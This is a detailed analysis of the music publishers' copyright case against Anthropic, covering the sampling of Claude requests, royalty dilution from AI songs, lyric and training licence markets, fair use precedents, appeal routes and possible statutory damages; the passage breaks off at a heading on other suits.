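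The 120,000 requests most likely came from the random sample of 5 million prompts and answers from Anthropic's records. Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Dispute Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) confirms that the sample covers six months, which matches the period of the requests. The separate set of about 15,000 keyword matches is too small to contain them.

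The parties had argued over how large the sample should be. According to the *Joint Discovery Submission re sampling protocol* (2025), Anthropic proposed 1 million records and assumed that 0.006 per cent of them would be relevant. The publishers objected that a single rate could not fit so many kinds of prompt. They wanted a margin of error of 5 per cent, Anthropic thought 25 per cent sufficient, and the court's order of May 2025 settled on 5 million records and a margin of about 11.3 per cent. These figures fit the standard formula for a rare event:

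relative margin of error ≈ 1.96 / √(n × p)

Here *n* is the number of records and *p* is the proportion that are relevant. At a rate of 0.006 per cent, 5 million records should contain about 300 relevant ones, which gives a margin of error of 11.3 per cent. Anthropic's 1 million records would have contained about 60, giving a margin of 25 per cent. The publishers' 5 per cent margin would have required more than 25 million records.

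Because of this history, it matters whether 120,000 is a count within the sample or an estimate for all of Claude's users. If it is a count within the sample, 2.4 per cent of the exchanges were requests for new lyrics, 400 times the rate that Anthropic had assumed for relevant records. The true total would then be far higher than 120,000, because the sample is a fraction of what Claude wrote in those months. If it is an estimate for all users, it is small for a product with so many of them. In a billion exchanges, for example, 120,000 would be 0.012 per cent. Oppenheim reportedly said that the chatbot "received" these requests, which fits the second reading slightly better but could describe either.

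The definition of a request is just as important. A father who asks for a song for his daughter's birthday and a teacher who asks for a rhyme about the planets have both requested synthetic lyrics. A songwriter who asks Claude to redo a chorus ten times may be counted as making ten requests, but Claude is helping that songwriter write a song, and one of the publishers may end up owning it.

Some requests may also have come from the publishers' own investigators. The court ordered the publishers to tell Anthropic how many of their prompts were in the 5 million. Those prompts probably make little difference to the total, since the publishers had produced only about 5,000 exchanges of their own that they relied on, and those included requests for existing songs.

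The figure is also old. Fact discovery was due to close in November 2025, so if the count comes from the sample, it covers a period at least a year before the hearing. A current count would probably be higher, because more people use Claude today and its recent models write better.

### AI songs on streaming services and charts

In their motion, the publishers say that AI songs made with tools like Claude are "saturating streaming platforms and even climbing the Billboard charts". Good evidence supports the first claim if saturation means uploads. Deezer, a French streaming service that uses its own software to detect AI music, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. On peak days, these tracks make up more than half of all uploads.

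Listeners mostly ignore AI tracks. According to Deezer, these tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, with bots playing the tracks to collect royalties. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, which lowers their share. A service that recommended them freely might see a larger one.

The chart evidence of harm to songwriters is weaker than it seems. "Walk My Walk", credited to an AI act called Breaking Rust, reached first place on Billboard's country song downloads chart in November 2025, but few people buy downloads now, and about 3,000 sales were enough. Another AI act, Xania Monet, appeared on Billboard's radio charts the same autumn. Telisha Jones, a poet in Mississippi, writes Monet's lyrics and uses the music generator Suno for the sound, so AI replaced the singer and the band rather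 than the lyricist.

Detection tools such as Deezer's analyse sound, so they will not flag a track on which a human sings words that Claude wrote. Such songs could be common without appearing in any of these figures.

### A royalty pool with 1 and then 3 per cent AI

A simple example shows how much dilution Deezer's range would cause. Suppose a service has a fixed pool of $100 million for a year, and a publisher's catalogue accounts for 1 per cent of all streams of human music. If P is the pool, s is the catalogue's share of human streams and a is the share of all streams that go to AI tracks, then:

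catalogue's income = P × s × (1 − a)

Without AI tracks, the catalogue earns $1 million. The table shows how its income changes as AI tracks take a larger share of streams, first if every stream earns royalties and then if the service discards 85 per cent of AI streams as fraudulent.

| AI share of streams | Income if all streams count | Income if the service discards 85% of AI streams |
|---|---|---|
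| None | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1% | $990,000 | about $998,500 |
| 3% | $970,000 | about $995,400 |

The losses in the last column are very small for one catalogue but larger in total. Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, according to IBA Global Insight's *Music matters*. If AI tracks had taken the same 1 to 3 per cent share there as on Deezer, they would have received $110 million to $330 million. After removing fraud at Deezer's rate, the loss would be roughly $17 million to $51 million. Most of this money goes to record companies and performers, and the part for songs pays for tunes as well as words, so lyricists would bear only a fraction of the loss.

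The pool is also growing, with Spotify's payments up by more than 10 per cent in 2025. If a pool grows by 10 per cent and AI tracks take 3 per cent of it, human music still receives 6.7 per cent more than the year before. This doesn't disprove harm, since human musicians would have received the full 10 per cent increase without the AI tracks. But it explains why a music company could suffer some dilution and still report excellent results, as Universal did.

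### What Universal told its investors

Universal Music Group is the parent of six of the eight plaintiffs. On 5 March 2026, its chief digital officer, Michael Nash, told financial analysts that the company saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. Eighteen days later, its publishing companies told Judge Lee that AI lyrics were seriously harming the market for their songs.

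According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sir Lucian Grainge talks AI strategy, Downtown, D2C, superfans, and more* (2026), Nash said that the ten leading AI acts of 2025 ranked between 7,049th and 92,141st in the world, and that their combined streams in the United States were less than 0.015 per cent of those of the top 50,000 artists. He put real listeners' consumption of AI music at less than half of one per cent. That agrees well with Deezer's numbers, because 15 per cent of a 3 per cent share is 0.45 per cent.

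According to Ingham's *On… Universal, Spotify, Virgin, and the 'leakage' causing analyst discomfort*, Nash went further the next month, pointing out that Universal had its highest share of the recorded music market since 2013 in the same year that AI uploads surged. He called this "empirical disproof" of the idea that AI dilution had reduced Universal's market share.

Anthropic relies heavily on these remarks. Nash had good reason to be accurate, because companies that mislead investors about something important can face lawsuits and penalties, while the publishers' lawyers were arguing for a particular result. A judge who has to choose between the two accounts might well prefer the one Universal gave to investors.

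But the remarks prove less than Anthropic needs. "Material" means large enough to matter to an investor. Universal's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was about €3.6 billion, so an investor might overlook a loss of half of one per cent, or €18 million, that would still matter to songwriters. Executives also have an incentive to reassure shareholders. Nash was speaking mainly about recordings and recording artists' royalties, whereas this case concerns songs. PayAuthors reports that, according to Anthropic, Universal publicly denied competitive harm to music publishing in particular, a denial that would be more directly relevant.

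Universal also had a specific reason to be confident. Nash said that under its contracts, streaming services remove "pure AI-generated content" before working out its artists' share of streams. Its chief executive, Lucian Grainge, said in a memo that such terms protect its songwriters too (quoted in Music Business Worldwide, 2026). In the worked example, Universal would then lose nothing to pure AI tracks, whatever the AI share was. Universal therefore avoids dilution partly because of its bargaining power, so its experience doesn't show what happens to a small publisher without such terms, or to Concord and ABKCO if their contracts differ.

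But the same contracts weaken the publishers' case. Their motion lists royalties diverted from the pool as a main form of harm, yet the largest of them has told investors that it is protected from this. The remaining harm would come from songs that mix human and machine work. A track on which a human sings Claude's words is presumably not "pure" AI, so it would still draw on the pool.

### 660 requests a day and 90,000 uploads

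Oppenheim's figure of 120,000 requests in six months is about 660 a day, while Deezer receives nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day. If every request had become a finished song on Deezer, Claude would have supplied the lyrics for about 0.7 per cent of the AI uploads. If listeners streamed those songs as often as other AI tracks, they would account for at most 0.02 per cent of all streams.

On this comparison, Claude contributes little to the large volume of AI music. This supports Sonal Mehta's argument for Anthropic that the publishers have found no market harm from Claude itself.

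The comparison can't show much more than that, because the two numbers measure different things at different times. If the 120,000 came from a 2025 sample, it would be fairer to use Deezer's estimate from April 2025, about 20,000 AI tracks a day. Claude's 660 a day would then be 3.3 per cent of that. A much bigger uncertainty is whether 120,000 is the total. If the publishers counted that many in a sample of, say, one exchange in a hundred, the real number would be about 66,000 a day, nearly three quarters of Deezer's current uploads, and we could no longer conclude that Claude hardly matters.

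Uploads also don't measure some kinds of harm. A shop that uses Claude's words in a radio advertisement has avoided paying a writer, but the jingle never appears on Deezer. Other songs appear only on Spotify or YouTube.

### From a request to a lost royalty

To show that the training caused harm, the publishers need every step between a request and a human songwriter's loss. The steps multiply:

songs displaced by the training = N × r × d × c

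N is the number of requests, and r is the share of them that lead to a song someone releases or uses. Of those songs, d is the share that would otherwise have used human lyrics, and c is the share of that displacement that would not have happened without Claude's training on song lyrics. With invented values of 10 per cent for r, 50 for d and 20 for c, 120,000 requests would displace 1,200 human lyrics in six months. If r were only 1 per cent, the number would be 120. Nobody has published reliable values for these terms. Judge Lee asked the publishers at the October hearing to explain the connection.

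The publishers' best examples deal with the first two steps together. An advertiser who needs a jingle would probably have paid somebody, so a lyric from Claude is likely to replace a human one. The publishers also describe a Spotify playlist, assembled by software, in which a song with AI lyrics takes a slot that would otherwise have gone to a human song, so the replacement is direct. By contrast, hardly any parent who wants a birthday song would have hired a lyricist.

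Claude's contribution to the wider flood of AI tracks is harder to establish, because Claude does not make audio. Anyone who wants a track needs a singer and musicians, or a generator such as Suno. Suno can write its own lyrics from a one-line description, so its users don't need Claude. Some people do write lyrics with Claude or another chatbot and paste them into a music generator. The publishers would need to know how many people do this, which a total for AI tracks does not show. The fraudulent tracks have even less to do with Claude, since bots will play a song regardless of its lyrics or whether it has any.

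The dispute about how much lyrics contribute to the model also matters here. A model trained without copyrighted lyrics could probably still write a passable verse, because its training data would include poems, hymns and many out-of-copyright songs. Copying harms the market only to the extent that Claude's lyrics are better than that model's. The difference may be large for current genres such as drill or K-pop and small for Christmas carols.

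The dispute over whether Anthropic needed the lyrics complicates both sides' arguments about market harm. If the publishers' songs are "fungible", as the publishers say Anthropic has admitted, Claude would write equally good lyrics without the 499 works, so copying them did not cause the competition. Anthropic can argue that lyrics made little difference to Claude, but that weakens its justification for copying them. The publishers can avoid their problem by arguing that Anthropic copied lyrics as a whole, though the lawsuit covers only 499 works.

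The expert evidence known so far doesn't fill these gaps. Anthropic's expert analysis of interest in online lyrics concerns people looking up existing songs and provides little evidence about demand for new ones. Concord Music Group and its co-plaintiffs cite interviews that Anthropic conducted through Claude, in which creative professionals worried about "streaming platform saturation" and human work "buried beneath it all". These comments are evidence of fear among people who know the business, but they don't measure lost income.

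### Evidence from other creative markets

Economists have measured displacement more directly in other markets. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found that after the release of ChatGPT, Upwork freelancers in the most exposed occupations, such as writing and editing, won about 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less than comparable freelancers in other fields. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found that advertisements for jobs that AI can easily do fell by 21 per cent compared with those for jobs that require manual skills.

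These results make the advertiser's jingle a more plausible example, because clients on such platforms pay for text written to order. They are weaker evidence about songs that people choose for pleasure, because many listeners, unlike a company buying a product description, care who wrote a song. In Universal's own survey of 28,000 people in 13 countries, 69 per cent of those who stream music said they were not interested in AI artists and 11 per cent said they were. But the survey question was about artists, and a listener may never know who wrote the words that a human artist sings.

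An online market for images is a closer parallel to a royalty pool. Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam, in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), studied a marketplace that began to allow AI-generated pictures. The number of pictures for sale rose sharply and buyers bought more, while some sellers of human-made pictures left. This is much like the dilution Chhabria described, but it is also competition that benefited buyers, which Alsup thought copyright should not prevent.

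*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, bears on the hardest step, the effect of training on particular works. The researchers asked trained writers and AI models to imitate well-known authors, then had readers compare the results without knowing which was which. They report that expert readers clearly preferred the human versions when the models worked from ordinary prompts, but preferred the AI version after a model was fine-tuned on an author's complete works. Training on specific works can therefore make a model's output a much better substitute for human writing.

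The experiment fits the publishers' case only loosely, though they would like to extend its result to lyrics. Fine-tuning on a single author focuses a model on that author's style, whereas Claude's training included each song among billions of other texts. The models that lost to the human writers had probably also been trained on many of the authors' books as part of their general training, which is the kind of training Anthropic defends. If anything, those models' loss helps Anthropic, while the fine-tuning result would help a plaintiff whose songs a company had used to build a dedicated songwriting model.

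Forecasts of market harm are more alarming than measurements of it. A 2024 study for CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, projected that AI would put 24 per cent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028. CISAC's members collect royalties for songwriters, so they have an interest in the finding, and the projection depends on AI music gaining an audience it did not have in 2025. But if the publishers are right that future harm counts under the law, a forecast at least covers the relevant period.

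### If every company did the same

The publishers argue that they need not trace losses to Claude. They cite the Ninth Circuit's decision in *McGucken v. Pub Ocean* (2022), about a website that had used a photographer's pictures of a temporary lake in Death Valley without a licence. The court held that a copyright owner need only show that the use would harm the potential market for the work "if the challenged use should become widespread". This rule comes from *Campbell*. Without it, each of a thousand websites could defend its use of a photograph by arguing that its own use did almost no damage.

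The rule largely answers the objection that Claude accounts for only a small part of the AI-generated material reaching the market. If every developer may train on lyrics without permission, the judge should consider the combined output of all their models, including the music generators. The comparison of 660 requests with 90,000 uploads is then a much weaker argument, because the uploads count as part of the conduct being judged. The rule also lets the publishers look beyond their 499 songs, since developers allowed to copy those would be allowed to copy any others.

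In *McGucken*, the website displayed the photographs themselves, so widespread use would clearly replace licences. Even if every developer trained on songs, synthetic lyrics would harm songwriters only if people chose them over human work, and only if the training was what made them good enough to choose. The harm should be measured against a world in which no developer trains on lyrics without permission. That world would still have AI songs. Universal has licensed music to the AI companies Udio and Klay Vision, whose products also compete with human songwriters.

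A more basic difficulty is that such training is already widespread. The makers of most leading language models have trained on huge collections of web text, and lyrics are common on the web. Present conditions are therefore fairly good evidence of what widespread training does, and so far a great many AI-generated songs have been uploaded but very few people listen to them. Nash himself told analysts, "We don't have to theorize about the future of AI saturation", which supports Anthropic's argument.

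The publishers can reply that the law protects the potential market, and that a figure from 2025 or 2026 measures it at an early stage. Uploads have grown by half since March, when Nash put them at 60,000 a day. Models improve quickly. Streaming services have also limited the damage by labelling AI tracks, deleting spam and refusing to pay for fraudulent streams, and a court need not assume that these measures will continue or keep working.

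On the public evidence, the publishers have shown how AI-written lyrics can harm the market for human songwriting and given a reason to expect that harm to grow, but they have not shown how much of it comes from training on lyrics. This is considerably more than the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* offered, and it may be enough to stop Anthropic from winning the fourth factor without a trial if Judge Lee accepts Judge Chhabria's theory. It falls short of the decisive showing Chhabria thought plaintiffs would need against a highly transformative use.

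## Whether Anthropic's copying harms the trade in lyric and training licences

Besides alleging market dilution, the publishers claim that Anthropic is damaging their trade in licences. They have long sold permission to display and adapt lyrics, and more recently have begun to sell permission to train AI models on songs. A lost training fee is much harder to count as harm than a lost display fee, because a website clearly needs a licence to post a complete lyric, but Judge Lee must still decide whether a developer needs one to train on it.

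### How a lyric reaches a search page

Concord Music Group and the other publishers say in their motion that they license lyrics to LyricFind and Musixmatch, which sublicense them to search engines such as Google and websites such as Lyrics.com. They also license lyrics directly to some companies, including Spotify, Apple Music, Facebook, YouTube and the lyric site Genius. People use these services to look up a song's words, identify a song from a line they remember or find a translation.

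Genius once published lyrics without paying but later agreed to take a licence, according to Gizmodo. In 2019 it sued Google, alleging that Google's search page displayed lyrics copied from its site and kept visitors away. Genius lost, largely because it did not own the songs. The publishers had less to fear from that dispute because Google got its lyrics through licensed suppliers, so they could still earn a fee from readers who never visited Genius. But when Claude gives someone a lyric, the licensed site loses a visitor and the publishers receive nothing.

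How much the publishers lose depends on their contracts with lyric sites. If a site pays a share of its advertising revenue, each missed visit costs the publisher a little. If it pays a fixed fee, the publisher loses nothing until the site asks for a lower price or gives up its licence.

The publishers' direct loss so far is probably small. Anthropic assumed that 0.006 per cent of records were relevant, which would be 60,000 in a billion exchanges. If each of those replaced a visit worth one cent to the publishers, an invented and probably generous figure, they would have lost $600. Including their full catalogues would raise the total, but hardly to an amount that would be significant for Universal.

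The publishers therefore rely on the argument that such copying, if it became widespread, would destroy their ability to license lyrics. This is plausible, because Google would have little reason to keep paying for lyrics if every AI assistant could recite any song without permission.

In a newer, separate lawsuit, Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell allege that Anthropic scraped the Musixmatch and LyricFind sites, according to Fortune (2026). If that is true, Anthropic took lyrics for free from companies whose business is supplying them under licence. But a licence to display lyrics would not necessarily have allowed training.

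### Samples, songbooks and greeting cards

The publishers also license lyrics for adaptations and products, including samples, remixes, sheet music, karaoke, books, greeting cards and merchandise. They say Claude's mash-up lyrics replace these licences.

The Ninth Circuit protects the market for authorised adaptations. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix*, it rejected a fair use defence for a book that combined Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with *Star Trek*. One reason was that the book's makers had not shown that their work left this market unharmed. Anthropic has the same burden if it defends mash-ups as fair use.

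Most buyers of these licences would need them anyway. A company that prints a famous chorus on a greeting card must get permission whether its designer found the words on Genius or got them from Claude, and the publishers can sue if it doesn't. The claim of lost sales is more convincing for private use, such as when someone asks Claude for the words and chords of a song to play at home instead of buying the sheet music.

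### What working guardrails would change

The effect of guardrails depends on which conduct the judge assumes would become widespread. The trade in licences to display lyrics might not survive if every developer released a model that behaved as Claude did in the publishers' 2023 tests. It would survive if all developers trained on lyrics but reliably stopped their models from reciting them, because people would still need licensed sites.

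The publishers, quoted in Complete Music Update, say Anthropic's newer guardrails "have still failed to comprehensively prevent" copying. But guardrails don't have to be perfect to protect the market, because few people would look up lyrics with a tool that refused nineteen requests out of twenty.

Even with guardrails, licensed sites such as Genius may lose some readers to Claude, which can name a song from a half-remembered line or explain what a verse means without repeating the words. But copyright does not cover a song's title or facts about its meaning, so Anthropic can fairly call this ordinary competition.

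### What AI companies have licensed

The publishers say copyright owners have made hundreds of agreements with AI developers, and that they themselves have licensed songs to several companies for training, including Udio and Klay Vision. The Recording Industry Association of America and its co-signers list many of the public deals. The law firm CMS describes another, between Warner and the music generator Suno.

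| AI company | Rights owners | Licensed material | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | Universal, Warner, Merlin (for independent labels) | Music | Music generator |
| Klay Vision | Universal, Warner, Sony | Music | Music generator |
| Stability AI | Universal, Warner | Music | Tools for making music |
| Suno | Warner | Music, including compositions | Music generator |
| ElevenLabs | Kobalt, a music publisher | Songs | Music generator |
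| Musixmatch | Publishing arms of Universal, Warner and Sony | Songs, including lyrics | Analysis, not generation |
| OpenAI | Associated Press, Vox Media, Time, The Atlantic | News and magazine text | General language model |
| Amazon | The New York Times | News and other editorial text | Amazon's AI products |

None of these deals is known to license song lyrics for training a general language model. The music licences mostly serve companies that generate songs, and the licences for general models cover journalism. North State Journal's *Sony, Warner, Universal sign AI music licensing deals with startup Klay* (2025) reports that the three major music groups' record labels and publishing arms all signed with Klay. Those licences therefore probably cover lyrics as well as recordings, but Klay is building a song generator rather than a general language model like Claude.

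The music bodies cite the Musixmatch deals as proof that "lyrics have also been licensed". Musixmatch's announcement (2025) described them as trial agreements covering more than 15 million works, for analytical and "non-generative" services. A month later, Music Business Worldwide reported, Musixmatch launched Music Lens, which gives publishers and record labels information about their catalogues. These deals license the analysis of songs, which is quite different from training a model that can write them.

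The Udio agreements are also hard to use as evidence of what a licence costs, because Udio was paying partly to end lawsuits. Semafor's *Major music studios strike licensing deals with AI firms* (2025) notes that both deals, with Universal and Warner, began as lawsuits.

The music bodies say the market for training data could exceed $30 billion by 2034, but the two forecasts they cite are lower, at $23.18 billion and "close to $30 billion". Song lyrics would be a tiny part of either figure.

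The lack of an exact match does not defeat the publishers' claim, because the fourth factor covers potential markets. In *VHT v. Zillow*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that licences for a handful of photographs showed a market that was more than hypothetical. The publishers also have the catalogues and royalty systems to sell training licences. Stratton argues in *Market-Based Licensing for Publishers’ Works Is Feasible. Big Tech Agrees* that developers can afford to license professionally created works and would need only a manageable number of licences. A lyrics licence for language models is therefore a realistic product. Anthropic mainly objects that the law does not entitle the publishers to charge for it.

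### The circularity problem

Suppose a critic quotes two lines of a song in a review without paying, and the publisher claims that it lost the fee it would have charged. The critic owed that fee only if the quotation was not fair use. If the lost fee counted as harm, the publisher would be assuming what it had to prove, and it could do so in every fair use case.

The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Lee, recognised this problem in *Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School* (2020), a case about student choirs that had performed arrangements of pop songs.

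The music publishers answer with *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994). Researchers at the oil company Texaco photocopied articles from scientific journals for their files. The journals' publishers had helped set up a clearing house that sold photocopying licences. The federal appeals court in New York held that the copying was not fair use, and it counted the lost licence fees as harm. To avoid circularity, it considered only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Under this test, a critic who quotes a line in a hostile review causes no loss of licence fees, because nobody sells licences for that, but Texaco had a practical way to buy a licence.

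This test is sensible, but it doesn't entirely remove the circularity, because companies pay for permission partly out of fear that they need it. Judge Dennis Jacobs pointed out in his dissent that a market in photocopying licences would not fully form unless courts first rejected the fair use defence.

The same is true of AI training. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing Isn’t the Enemy of AI Innovation, It’s the Backbone* warns that a fair use ruling would "completely eviscerate" the market in training licences. If so, the market depends on whether training is fair use, and can hardly help a judge decide that question.

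Some licences would survive such a ruling because they provide more than permission. A news agency, for example, can supply a clean archive and future stories. According to Publishers Weekly (2026), the book and news publishers supporting the music publishers say that licensing gives AI companies "high-quality materials". Lyrics are harder to sell on that basis because anyone can read them online, so a developer that licensed them would be paying mostly for permission.

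### Why *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rejected the lost fees

The court in *Texaco* did not consider the photocopying transformative, since the copies served much the same purpose as the journals, and this may also limit the decision's relevance here. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), the same court considered a book that reproduced small images of Grateful Dead concert posters to illustrate a history of the band. The archive that owned the posters had been willing to license them. The court held that an owner does not suffer market harm by losing fees for a transformative use, even if it has begun to sell licences for that use.

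Judges Alsup and Chhabria both rejected the claim that training harmed a market for training licences. In his *Order on Fair Use*, Alsup held that copyright law did not entitle the authors to exploit such a market. Chhabria called the argument circular, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains. According to Copyhype, the authors in both cases had offered evidence that the market existed. Neither judge rejected the claim for lack of deals, so evidence of more deals would probably not have changed the result.

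In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, by contrast, Judge Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, as IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright* (2026) notes. He had already found that Ross's use was not transformative, so his decision fits the same pattern, in which lost training fees count only when the copying serves the same purpose as the original.

The music bodies object that this lets the first factor decide the fourth, which they say *Warhol* forbids. They also argue that the decisions AI companies cite involved only speculative markets, but their account of those decisions is too favourable to their own side. They say the archive in *Bill Graham* failed to show a market, although the court's reasoning did not depend on that. They quote a 2014 ruling on library scanning as saying that lost licensing revenue counts "when the use serves as a substitute for the original", replacing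 the court's word "only" with an ellipsis.

In *Kadrey*, Meta gave the example of an artist who copies books to make confetti. Authors could offer a confetti licence, but few people would say that an unpaid fee harmed their books. The music bodies answer that AI-written lyrics compete with songs, whereas confetti does not compete with books. That is a good reply, but it relies on competition from the output, which is the dilution argument again, and the unpaid fee adds little to that argument.

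The training licence argument is therefore unlikely to decide the case on its own. If Judge Lee finds that training Claude on lyrics was highly transformative, she will probably disregard the licence fees. If she finds that Anthropic copied lyrics to supply lyrics, *Texaco* fits much better, but the publishers would then have won the first factor and would need the argument less.

### What Judge Lee found missing in 2025

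Judge Lee considered both lyric and training licences when she refused the preliminary injunction in March 2025. The publishers argued that continued training on their lyrics would weaken their position with existing licensees and in future talks with AI developers.

On lyric licensing, she found no evidence that training had reduced the fees paid by lyric sites or aggregators, which she said "do not compete with Claude". Sookman (2025) quotes her remark that the publishers had not identified "any lost licensing deal", or any deal they were forced to renegotiate on worse terms. On training licences, she found that the publishers had given no specifics about how Anthropic's conduct affected their talks with other developers.

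The publishers' own evidence showed that the market for training licences had grown during the lawsuit, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit*. The judge reasoned that if other developers were buying licences, a court could work out what Anthropic owed, so money would be an adequate remedy. She also declined to "define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had decided whether training was fair use. This is another form of the circularity problem, but she raised it as a reason to wait and did not say how she would resolve it.

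To get an injunction, the publishers had to prove that they were likely to suffer harm that money could not repair. Fair use is an easier test for them, because Anthropic has the burden of proof and harm to a potential market is enough. The gaps in the evidence that led the publishers to lose their bid for an injunction in 2025 could therefore count against Anthropic, at least if the judge does not find the training highly transformative.

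The publishers can now also point to the Udio and Klay agreements of October and November 2025, which show that AI companies license songs from them and not only news from other owners. The agreements are good evidence that a market exists, but weak evidence that Anthropic has harmed it. In their motion, the publishers call the market "already thriving and well established" and then say that Anthropic "is destroying" it while it develops. They can reconcile these claims by arguing that the market would have grown faster if Anthropic had paid. But they would need evidence that a developer refused a licence, or offered less, because Anthropic had taken lyrics for free, and no such developer is publicly known.

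The publishers also don't name a lost or cheaper deal in their motion's argument about lyric licensing. They say Claude "threatens" their revenues from existing licensees and cite their statement of facts, so Judge Lee may have seen more detailed evidence than the public has.

The judge's 2025 finding that lyric sites do not compete with Claude matters less now, because it concerned only training and she now has the publishers' evidence that Claude supplied the words of all 499 songs. If Anthropic made the copy, counting a licence fee lost through that output as harm is not circular, because displaying a complete lyric already requires a licence unless some special justification applies. For that claim, the publishers mainly have to show that people would use Claude as a lyric site, which is harder the better the guardrails work.

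## What a ruling could change for other copyright cases

Judge Lee's ruling will bind only the publishers and Anthropic, but it is likely to influence many other cases. She is also handling two newer lyrics suits against Anthropic. Whoever loses this case will probably appeal to the Ninth Circuit, whose decision would bind federal trial judges in California and eight other western states.

### Four possible rulings and the route to an appeal

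A party can normally appeal only after a final judgment, when the trial court has nothing left to decide. How soon the Ninth Circuit hears this case therefore depends on how much of it the ruling resolves.

The case could be appealed soonest if Anthropic won completely. Judge Lee would have to find that the training was fair use and that Claude's output was either fair use or not Anthropic's own copying, and she would have to reject the claim over removed copyright notices. That would end the case, and the publishers would have 30 days to appeal. Her reason for excusing the output would matter a great deal to other AI companies. If she held that users make the copies, the ruling would help almost any company that runs a chatbot. A holding that supplying a complete lyric is fair use would be hard to reconcile with *Leadsinger*, the Ninth Circuit's karaoke decision.

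If the judge ruled that only the training was fair use, the output claim would go to a jury, or to a decision on damages if she held Anthropic liable. The publishers would need permission to appeal the training ruling before the output claim was resolved. Rule 54(b) lets a judge enter final judgment on one claim while others continue, but the publishers pleaded training and output together in a single count of direct infringement, so Anthropic could object that they are one claim.

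The other way is a certified appeal under section 1292(b) of the federal judicial code. The trial judge must certify that the ruling involves a controlling question of law on which there is substantial ground for disagreement, and that an early appeal may end the case sooner. The appeals court must then agree to hear it. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* reached the Third Circuit this way. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, however, Judge Chhabria refused in the summer of 2026 to certify the question whether pirating a work for training infringes copyright even if the eventual use is fair. According to Williams, the judge called the question difficult but expected a final judgment before long. Judge Lee might also refuse to certify an appeal if only a short trial on output remained.

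If the judge rejected fair use altogether, the case would move to Anthropic's other defences and then to damages. Either side could insist on a jury for statutory damages, as the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998). Anthropic could ask for a certified appeal first. It could appeal an injunction immediately without permission, but the publishers do not seek one in their motion. They could ask for an injunction after winning on liability, but they would have to overcome the judge's 2025 view that money could make up for any harm.

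The fourth possibility is that Judge Lee finds genuine disputes about the facts and sends fair use to a jury. Neither side can ordinarily appeal such a decision. There is no trial date, since she left the trial schedule open in her *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026). A jury could decide how Anthropic chose its training text, or whether AI songs displace human ones, but under *Google v. Oracle* the final weighing of fair use is a legal question that appeals judges consider afresh. In that case a jury found for Google in 2016, an appeals court reversed in 2018, and the Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021. A trial would give other courts the least guidance, because juries do not explain their verdicts.

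Even a certified appeal is slow. The Third Circuit decided *Ross* 19 months after Judge Bibas's ruling, and at that pace an appeal from a ruling in February 2027 would be decided in September 2028. *Kadrey* could reach the Ninth Circuit sooner, and the court might then decide whether training a language model is transformative before it sees the lyrics case. The judges would learn less from *Kadrey* about market dilution, because the plaintiffs offered no evidence of it.

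### What 499 songs could cost

The table applies the statutory damages rates to the music suits whose size is known, and includes the roughly $3,000 a book that Anthropic paid to settle the authors' piracy claims. Sony and Warner have given their total only as "tens of thousands", so the last row shows the cost per 10,000 songs.

| Works | At $750 | At $3,000 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
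| 499 (this case) | $374,250 | $1.5 million | $15.0 million | $74.9 million |
| 493 (BMG) | $369,750 | $1.5 million | $14.8 million | $74.0 million |
| 20,517 (publishers' second suit) | $15.4 million | $61.6 million | $615.5 million | $3.08 billion |
| Each 10,000 (Sony and Warner) | $7.5 million | $30 million | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

To get the more than $3 billion they demand in their second suit, the publishers would need the maximum statutory damages for essentially every song. To get any statutory damages, a copyright owner must generally have registered the work before the infringement began, or within three months of publishing it. To get more than $30,000 per work, the owner must also prove that the infringement was wilful. In the Ninth Circuit, this means the defendant knew it was infringing, or acted with reckless disregard for, or wilful blindness to, the owner's rights.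 Proof of wilfulness only raises the maximum, and a jury can still award much less.

Wilful infringement will be hard to prove for training. Anthropic can say it believed the law allowed it to train on copyrighted text, and that Judge Alsup later agreed. The publishers have a better chance of proving wilfulness for output, because of the 2023 memo about memorisation and Amodei's testimony. The evidence looks worst for Anthropic on piracy. *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that the complaint in that suit quotes co-founder Benjamin Mann calling Library Genesis, a pirate library, "sketchy AF". The complaint also says that an Anthropic team had called the library a "blatant violation of copyright".

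Anthropic could easily pay the maximum of $74.9 million in this case, which is about two days' revenue at the annual rate of nearly $14 billion that the publishers cited in March. The $3.08 billion in the second suit would be about 80 days' revenue. The first case matters financially mostly because the court's reasoning could apply to much longer lists of songs.

A court might not allow the largest totals. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a case about unwanted automated phone calls, the Ninth Circuit held that total statutory damages can be large enough to violate the constitutional right to due process. But the law on copyright notices provides separate damages of up to $25,000 per violation, which would add as much as $513 million if there were one violation for every song in the second suit.

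### The other music suits against Anthropic

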